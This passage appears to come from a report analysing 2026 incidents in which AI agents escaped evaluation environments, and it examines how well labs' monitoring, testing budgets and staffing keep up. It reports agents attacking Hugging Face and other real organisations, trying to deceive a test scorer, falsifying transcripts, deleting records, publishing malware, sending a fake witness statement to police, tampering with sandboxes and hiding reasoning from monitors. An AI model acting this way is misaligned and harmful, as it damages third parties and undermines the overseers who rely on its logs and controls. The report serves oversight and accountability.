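This estimate is plausible but optimistic. During its investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour in this incident, and they may do worse on an incident that looks different. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June the on-call staff received an alert and let the run continue.

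The test itself also needed checking. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% were among those 198. Some of the 198 were impossible because the flaw that the model was supposed to exploit wasn't exploitable. Staff could have used the list of unsolved tasks to decide which tasks to verify first and which runs to watch most closely. Deleting every unsolved task isn't a solution, because a test needs hard tasks to measure stronger models.

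After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, which the original runs had lacked. Telling a model which systems are off limits doesn't necessarily make it worse at attacking the permitted ones, so testers could keep those instructions even when they remove other safeguards.

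### What METR found

METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many already had a way to produce a correct answer, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it legitimately, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Much of the activity was aimed at getting past this check, but OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, as far as METR could tell.

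METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This weakens any process that relies on reading transcripts after a run. A lab that uses transcripts to reconstruct an incident also needs records its models cannot change, such as logs kept on a separate system.

The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and gave much of the work to AI agents that they described as often unreliable, so their counts are estimates. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies. Their work gives some independent support to the evidence about the agents under investigation, but the explanation of why staff missed the warnings comes only from OpenAI.

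### Eighty-four days to report, two and a half hours to stop

In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI agents had breached a portal for Medicare statistics. The agents accessed both public and non-public files. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia, which runs the portal.

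Those 84 days may include time before OpenAI noticed the breach and time spent deciding what to report. Better monitoring would shorten the first, and a firm deadline for telling victims would shorten the second. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes his explanation that staff were working through "petabytes of agent activity logs". The volume of logs could explain slow discovery, but it is a poor reason to delay a warning once staff know which organisation the agents entered, because the victim may need to close the same weakness or check what else the agents changed.

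In the same week, OpenAI also disclosed 53 instances in which agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. It disclosed that its agents had accessed US government websites too, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI did not consider any of the actions on the government sites to be breaches.

Detection was much faster on 20 September, when a research model in training got past network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The alert came within 15 minutes. In July, the alert that led to OpenAI's investigation came 11 days after the agents regained internet access.

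The automatic stop then failed, and training continued for two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand. If the alert was severe enough to fall under OpenAI's rule requiring a pause within 30 minutes, training continued for about five times as long as the rule allowed.

OpenAI had improved its ability to notice problems more than its ability to stop them. Its ability to stop them should be easier to test, because staff can rehearse an emergency stop on a harmless training run without having to predict how a model will misbehave. OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models after this failure.

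### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records for similar cases two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported three cases, each at a different organisation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on 9 September 2026, reported a fourth.

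All four incidents occurred in security exercises built by one partner, which SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* names as Irregular. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional organisation's computer. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the same kind of configuration mistake had left the connection open each time.

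The earliest incident, in January, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. In the others, Opus 4.7 downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records; Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed; and an unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.

The connection check that Anthropic now requires would probably have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Live monitoring would also have had plenty of time to work, since the incidents comprised seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

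In the January case, the model accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the task impossible. It tried to exit the exercise eight times without success, then looked for another way to finish and attacked an outside machine. A working exit that alerted the testers might have ended the incident before any harm occurred.

### How Anthropic searched for more cases

The first search covered 141,006 transcripts and found three incidents comprising six runs, or about one in every 23,500. Anthropic normally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from most evaluations, which could easily miss a problem this rare. If staff had checked a random 1% of the transcripts, they would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶).

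The search also missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant records, partly because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. Anthropic found the missing set, which included the January incident, in August while collecting files for a planned outside investigation by METR.

Anthropic then ran a much wider second scan of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

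Finding all four known cases is a useful but limited test of the scan. If the scan had an independent chance m of missing each incident, it would find all four with probability (1 − m)⁴, which stays above 5% until m reaches about 53%. The result therefore can't rule out a scan that misses half of all cases. The test was also easier than finding an unknown incident, because staff knew about these four when they designed the search. The result makes many undiscovered serious breaches less likely, but it doesn't show that there were none.

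On 9 October, Anthropic described further, less serious cases of unauthorised or mistaken actions in its evaluations and internal work, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが"軽微な違反"をやりたい放題*. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder to a police website. The police system classed the message as spam, so it never reached the investigators. Anthropic told the police on 8 October. It judged that the cases had done little real-world harm, and decided to stop internet access in all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

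### Why Anthropic revised its first account

In July, Anthropic treated the incidents as mainly operational failures. It thought the models had attacked real organisations because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It also accepted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written.

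The company changed its view after rerunning parts of the incidents with different evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped in the original run but kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

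The UK AI Security Institute's July test, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design, supports the revised account. The model tried and failed to attack a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the same attack in 83% of reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This large difference suggests that Mythos 5 itself was part of the problem.

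Under Anthropic's revised account, misconfiguration was only part of the cause, so securing the test environments would not be enough. The company's pre-release audits for dangerous tendencies had also failed, and it admitted that they "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, but Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

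Anthropic has since added such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs of a simulated version of its own incident. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. This is much better but still worrying for a company that runs its tests thousands of times. Anthropic is cautious about applying either figure to real use, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

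Anthropic also tested its newer monitors on the old incidents. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a new kind of monitor that reviews reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried Anthropic most. This is a good reason to use both, and to rely more on the live monitors during dangerous tests.

### Representative Casar's criticism

US Representative Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that its answers to an earlier letter from members of Congress were insufficient. He complained that the company had not released its logs or said how often the models it used internally had acted outside their permitted environments over the past year. He noted that the earliest incident publicly known at the time had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic had begun its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. He argued that nothing in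 the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have detected the incidents.

Anthropic's timeline supports him on that last point. The company searched its records within two days of learning about OpenAI's incident and reported what it found a week later. That was a fast response, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have found its own incidents without hearing about OpenAI's.

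Casar had also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week after his letter, the company disclosed the fourth in a published document. Anthropic answered some of his other complaints by describing the reruns in the same document, and it released the Mythos 5 transcript. He also wanted to know whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before the review began. That was worth asking, because staff at OpenAI had noticed warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

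### Eleven months without a biological filter

The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters came from a setting that was meant for internal use but also applied to the platforms where contractors rate and test models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026.

Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet the contractors. According to The Next Web, many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated of the two kinds of attacker that Anthropic's policy covers. The company acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. Most of the contractors' access allowed open-ended conversations, so the missing filters mattered more than if the contractors had only rated fixed answers.

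To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly worrying misuse.

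This is fairly reassuring about what happened, although an AI reviewer can miss a request that seems harmless on its own. It is much less reassuring about the checks, because Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in the risk report it published in February 2026, while the filters were still off. Its assessment at the time, which assumed better protection than the company had, was that its models posed a "very low" risk. Anthropic has since raised that assessment to "low".

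Anthropic sensibly concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely. Staff could look for them by taking a request that the filters should block, sending it through every route to a model, and seeing whether it gets through. This check needs only a complete list of routes, without the new science that an audit of a model's tendencies requires.

### What were the "tens of thousands" of incidents?

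The problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, Google confirmed a report that its Gemini models had hacked three companies earlier in 2026. Kumari lists an incident with Meta's Muse Spark among the cases that exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls.

The largest figure came from Axios on 26 September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and that the total could grow much larger. She relied on unnamed sources and did not break down the total by company.

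An incident in this count was any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, whether or not the attempt succeeded and whether it happened in testing or in the real world. Some came from exercises similar to red-teaming, in which testers tried to make the model misbehave. Most were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies, so the total of tens of thousands is not a count of breaches like the one at Hugging Face.

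Mills's sources put the number of test runs at hundreds of thousands "or more", which is too vague to calculate a rate. If there were 500,000 runs, 20,000 incidents would be a rate of 4%. If there were as many runs as transcripts in Anthropic's second scan, 481 million, the rate would be about 0.004%. Many of the runs also came from tests designed to provoke misconduct, so even an accurate rate would not describe ordinary use. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape or tamper with its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in two tests whose tasks could not be solved any other way.

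METR had documented only 44 incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the Hugging Face attack is one incident if investigators count events and about 700 if they count the agents that took part. Until labs agree on what counts as one incident and publish the number of runs, a rising total could mean that models are behaving worse, that labs are running more tests, or that staff are reading more of the logs.

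## What staff, time and money do the checks get?

Labs publish a good deal about the tests they run but very little about what they spend on them. Anthropic has released the most figures, some because it was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. For the other labs, the evidence is mostly a few survey answers and what testers and employees have told reporters.

### How many people do the checks?

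The Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe their technical safety teams and say roughly how many full-time researchers and engineers each one had. Z.ai was the only company to give a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI listed eight sub-teams and projects. Anthropic named its groups for alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red-teaming and safeguards. Meta named one team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment and another for AI security. No answer from Google DeepMind appears in the published results. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but xAI didn't answer the survey, so the lack of evidence may reflect secrecy as much as a lack of staff.

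Staff numbers would have been of limited help because of how the institute defines technical safety. Its definition includes people who study how models work internally, who may never test a model before release, and leaves out many of the security staff who protect the weights. A lab could truthfully report a large safety team and still have only a few people running capability assessments.

Anthropic disclosed that it had about 5,300 employees in total at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's share prospectus. The roughly 150 product engineers it reassigned in April would be about 3% of that total, or a larger share if the company was smaller in April. Anthropic also moved some researchers from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and its product teams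 stopped developing most new features.

This is the best-documented case of a lab shifting people from building products to protecting them. It is a weaker measure of staffing because the moves were temporary and Anthropic has not said how many people worked on security before or afterwards. Anthropic's need to borrow 150 engineers suggests that its permanent team was too small for the work it faced in April. But much of that work was a backlog, such as retiring old systems, which a company can clear once without hiring permanent staff.

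By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments for training faster than it could vet them. Software reviewed every environment, but a person had to rule on each one it flagged, and there were too few reviewers to keep up. Faulty tasks began to accumulate faster than staff could fix or remove them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and asked the people who had made them to test and repair them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use during the freeze. Pausing new tasks was quicker than hiring more reviewers, but a lab can't do that every time reviewers fall behind.

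People also review little of what Anthropic's own agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An after-the-fact monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and researchers read about 50 of them by hand, or one in 2,000. That may be enough if the software reliably puts the worst cases first. But if 50 is all that staff have time to read, some serious cases could go unread in a bad week.

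Output per employee is rising too. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude was writing about 90% of the company's code by September. Even a security team that had grown tenfold over the same period would have had less time to review each line.

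Departures have attracted more attention than hiring, but they are weak evidence of the size of the teams. The website The State of AI reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February and wrote in a letter that the world was in peril. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September and had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Sharma's departure took an experienced person away from the checks, but Coxon's did not, because he worked on pretraining. It is unclear whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July.

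### Days or weeks?

External evaluators need enough time with a model before release, and enough requests to test it properly. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous period they had given any external evaluator, two answered "more than two weeks". The next option was more than three weeks, so the longest period at each was apparently between two and three weeks. Three companies said they let evaluators send more requests than ordinary customers, up to a cap. Two of them, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, added that the cap could depend on what was technically feasible.

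Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers also said they often had to share a single connection to the model with others and soon reached its usage limit. These accounts are compatible with the survey, which asked only about the longest period, and the testers may have been talking about other models. Most of the testers are anonymous, and nobody has published a list of how long each tester had with each model. Labs could easily provide one, since they grant the access.

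A daily token cap limits testing more when the deadline is short. Suppose an evaluator wants to run 200 hacking tasks ten times each, and every attempt uses 2 million tokens. The test needs 4 billion tokens, or ten days at a cap of 400 million a day. An evaluator with only five days has to drop half the tasks or half the attempts. If the model solves a particular task in one attempt out of ten, cutting the attempts from ten to five lowers the chance of seeing at least one success from 65% to 41%. The evaluator may then wrongly report that the model can't do the task.

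Complaints of this kind go back to at least July 2024, when The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed employees, that OpenAI had squeezed the final safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The report is consistent with outside red-teamers having had several months with GPT-4o, because they worked on earlier versions and the employees were complaining about the final tests.

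In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting just days to assess its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That is a reasonable answer for existing tests, since software can repeat in an hour what once took people weeks, but a weaker one for dangers nobody has thought of yet. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

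The length of any one testing period would matter less if testers had a longer relationship with the lab, because evaluators who already know a lab's models and systems can do more in a week than newcomers can. OpenAI told the institute that METR had skipped a direct evaluation of GPT-5.5 partly because the two were already working on a pilot in which METR regularly assesses the risks from automated research and loss of control. But such arrangements help only the few organisations that have them.

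Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short, access is limited and tests are costly because labs let outsiders in voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who wants another two weeks has to ask for them as a favour, and the company may lose customers to a rival in the meantime.

### The price of a harder test

Once models have saturated a test, evaluators need a harder one, and building harder cybersecurity tests has become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models for others, told Axios that it had been asked to build a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Published flaws are unsuitable because information about them may be in a model's training data.

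To build the test responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, on the market where hackers sell them. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Buying 50 of them for a test would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, not including the cost of running models on it. The test would also go out of date, because a responsible buyer would want the software's maker to fix the flaws, and fixed flaws tend to become public.

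That is a lot for a small testing company but very little for a frontier lab. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Even at the higher price, 50 zero-days would have cost less than a thousandth of that. Labs could therefore afford tests that the evaluators they rely on cannot, and could split the cost among themselves. Whether anyone should put more money into the zero-day market is a separate question.

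According to Canal, one frontier lab told him that its model could instead use the open internet to find new flaws by itself. This would avoid the purchase price, but it would also give a model in a hacking test access to real organisations' systems, as happened by mistake in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed that month.

The cost of running models is also rising, because harder tests tend to need longer attempts. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gives outside evaluators credits for this when they need them. The credits pay for the use of OpenAI's model, but not for the evaluators' salaries or test materials. They also don't lift caps on requests, so an evaluator who reaches a daily cap has to wait until the next day, even with unlimited credit.

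### What share of computing power goes to safety?

Salaries and vulnerabilities are hard to compare across labs, so people often ask what share of a lab's computing power goes to safety. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. It said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike was to lead the work.

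Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never came close to 20%. Leike's statement supports the claim that the team had trouble getting computing power, but the 20% claim rests on the unnamed sources because OpenAI has not published how much the team received.

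The pledge's wording would have made it hard to enforce even with full records. It set no yearly amount. It also fixed the overall amount at 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so if the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs report how they divide their computing power, and gave Anthropic's own figures as a first example. Mint reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety work. Safety work's share was about 12% of the part used by AI systems that were doing research themselves. Anthropic's safety researchers therefore seem to rely more heavily on AI agents than its other researchers do.

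These percentages are easy to confuse with each other and with the cost of OpenAI's monitoring, although each has a different base.

| Figure | Share of what? | What kind of figure is it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (OpenAI, 2023) | Computing power secured by July 2023, spread over four years | A promise |
| About 6% (Anthropic, July 2026) | All computing power used for AI research and development | Anthropic's measurement of one week |
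| About 12% (Anthropic, July 2026) | Computing power used by AI systems doing that research | Anthropic's measurement of the same week |
| Roughly 20% (OpenAI, August 2026) | Computing power needed to run the model being monitored | OpenAI's statement of what monitoring costs |

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its two figures conservative. It also reports Anthropic's caution that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. Both points are fair. Training a large model takes far more computing power than reading its transcripts, so there is no reason to expect equal shares. The figures also cover a week that ended on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic then had Claude search huge numbers of transcripts for similar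 incidents, so its share for August may well have been higher.

Still, 6% is the only measured figure of its kind that a frontier lab has offered here, and it will be most useful if the lab measures it again. If the share falls while the research budget grows, safety work may still get more computing power each month, but it will get less relative to the work it is supposed to check.

### What Anthropic told investors

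The draft of Anthropic's share prospectus that reporters saw in September gave no figure for spending on safety research (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). In the draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", said that the returns on it were unclear, and said that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety.

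Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing. The safety budget can't be calculated as 6% of the computing bill, because the bill also pays for running Claude for customers, while the 6% covers only research in one week of a different year. That calculation would also leave out salaries, which may be the larger part of the cost of safety work.

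Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, so the phrase "limited funds" does not mean that it was short of cash. It had also committed to far larger payments in the coming years, $900.9 billion by Mint's count, mostly for computing. With that much cash, a lack of money does not convincingly explain any important check that Anthropic left undone in 2026. A shortage of chips or qualified people is more plausible, because neither is easy to get at short notice.

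In the risk section of its IPO filing, Anthropic acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that some capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Wang and Soni noted that the September draft had also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier.

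Companies going public list every risk they can think of, partly because an undisclosed one can lead to lawsuits, so the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus don't necessarily mean that it is releasing, or will release, models it hasn't had time to test. But Anthropic also told investors that its revenue depends on new models, and the checks start again with each one, which explains where the pressure on testing comes from.

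Some evidence suggests that Anthropic will accept delays for safety. According to The Indian Express, the public filing of 26 October disclosed that the company had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Such a delay can cost a lab far more than a few extra evaluators would. thezvi nonetheless thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and pointed out that the company wants any general slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

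OpenAI offers nothing comparable. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June. At the end of September, the Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled that the company would not go ahead with the sale amid growing safety risks.

### What employees say about the unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, reports what more than two dozen people said about debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some of these models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and even whether to train new ones.

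Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others weren't convinced and wanted training to stop. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

In the replies Mills printed, neither company denied the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It also said that it might slow down or hold models back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work.

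Two dozen sources, though many for a news story, are few for two companies of this size, one of which has more than 5,000 employees. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter than people who think things are going well. So the report is good evidence of a serious dispute but poor evidence of how many employees are on each side. Readers also can't tell how many sources had tested the models themselves and how many were repeating what colleagues had said.

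But employees who own shares could lose money if the public decides their company's products are too dangerous to sell, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. Named people have also made similar claims, including Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". This supports the sources' claim that control is falling behind, but not the stronger claim that some models may be impossible to control.

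The sources gave no figures for staff, budgets or testing time, so this report can't show that the checks lack any of these. The main problem they reported was that researchers have not found a technical way to control the most advanced models, and that some models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. If that is right, having more reviewers read more transcripts would help only a little, and the companies would need more time before each new model for research that might not succeed.

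## Why might the checks fall behind, and does the argument hold?

Some people think the checks will fall behind however many staff and however much money a lab gives them. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, gives the core of the argument. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) As models do more of the research, each new one arrives sooner, which leaves less time to verify that it is safe before it helps to build the next. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

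1. Models' capabilities are growing quickly, at a rate that researchers can measure.
2. Tests, reviews and defences take time to build.
3. Models become harder to test as they improve.
4. Competition limits how long a lab can wait for its checks to catch up.

Anyone who accepts all four should expect the gap to persist, and to widen if progress speeds up.

### How fast are capabilities growing?

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

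In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. METR had just changed its set of tasks, and on the old set the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The change lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although the models were the same.

The horizon of any one strong model is much less certain than the trend. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a 13-fold range, or about 3.7 doublings, which equals about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that could show where it would start to fail. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight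 hours or less.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This partly answers Witkin's objection in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were unusually fast or slow at everything, correcting the times would shift every horizon without changing the growth rate. The growth rate would change if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

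However, each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal step in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, then get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

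The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of cyberattack tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, based on models released up to October 2025. It called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter. In December 2026 the institute called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

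METR's November investigation of Anthropic provides the newest estimate of whether capability growth is speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

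The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI doing research, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The cause matters for forecasts, since growth that depends on spending should slow when spending does. It matters much less to people testing models now, because they receive new models sooner either way.

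*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own update that month, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

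The premise about growth therefore holds for well-defined tasks whose results software can check. Much hacking is like this, because an attacker soon knows whether a break-in has worked. The premise is weaker for biology, where success depends partly on what someone can do in a laboratory.

### How long does a harder test last?

Suppose that a test suite becomes useless when models' horizon reaches the length of its longest tasks, and that testers then start building a new suite. If the horizon doubles every D months and the new tasks are k times as long, models will catch up with them after D × log₂(k) months. If the suite takes B months to build, its useful life is what remains:

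useful life = D × log₂(k) − B

If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, making a test suite's tasks four times as long extends its useful life by two doublings, or eight months. If the new suite takes six months to build, only two of those months remain when it is ready.

| Horizon doubles every | New tasks, compared with the old | Time to build | Useful life |
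|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 times as long | 6 months | 2 months |
| 8 months | 4 times as long | 6 months | 10 months |
| 3 months | 4 times as long | 6 months | None |
| 4 months | 8 times as long | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 2 times as long | 6 months | None: models catch up 2 months before it is ready |
| 4 months | 4 times as long | 3 months | 5 months |

The UK institute's upper bound for the doubling time on cyber tasks up to 2025 is eight months, while METR's estimate since 2024 is close to three months. A test that takes six months to build could therefore last most of a year or be obsolete by the time it is finished, depending on a growth rate that researchers still dispute.

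Testers could make the new tasks much longer, but longer tasks take more time to build. Testers also usually need people to attempt the tasks to learn how hard they are. Timing three people on each of 50 eight-hour tasks takes 1,200 hours of skilled work, which 20 people could finish in a week and a half. With 64-hour tasks it takes 9,600 hours, or 12 weeks for the same 20 people. Hiring more people would shorten the work, but timing someone on a three-month task still takes three months. Testers can estimate the times instead, but that makes it less certain what a score means.

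The calculation rests on the pessimistic assumption that testers wait for the old suite to fail before they start building the next one. A well-funded team could always have the next suite under construction, but would still have to guess how hard to make the tests for models that nobody has seen yet.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) guessed wrong in 2026, although its approach was right. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a series of harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to the Jakarta Post. Unlike the earlier simulation, it had strong security and no planted route for the model to find.

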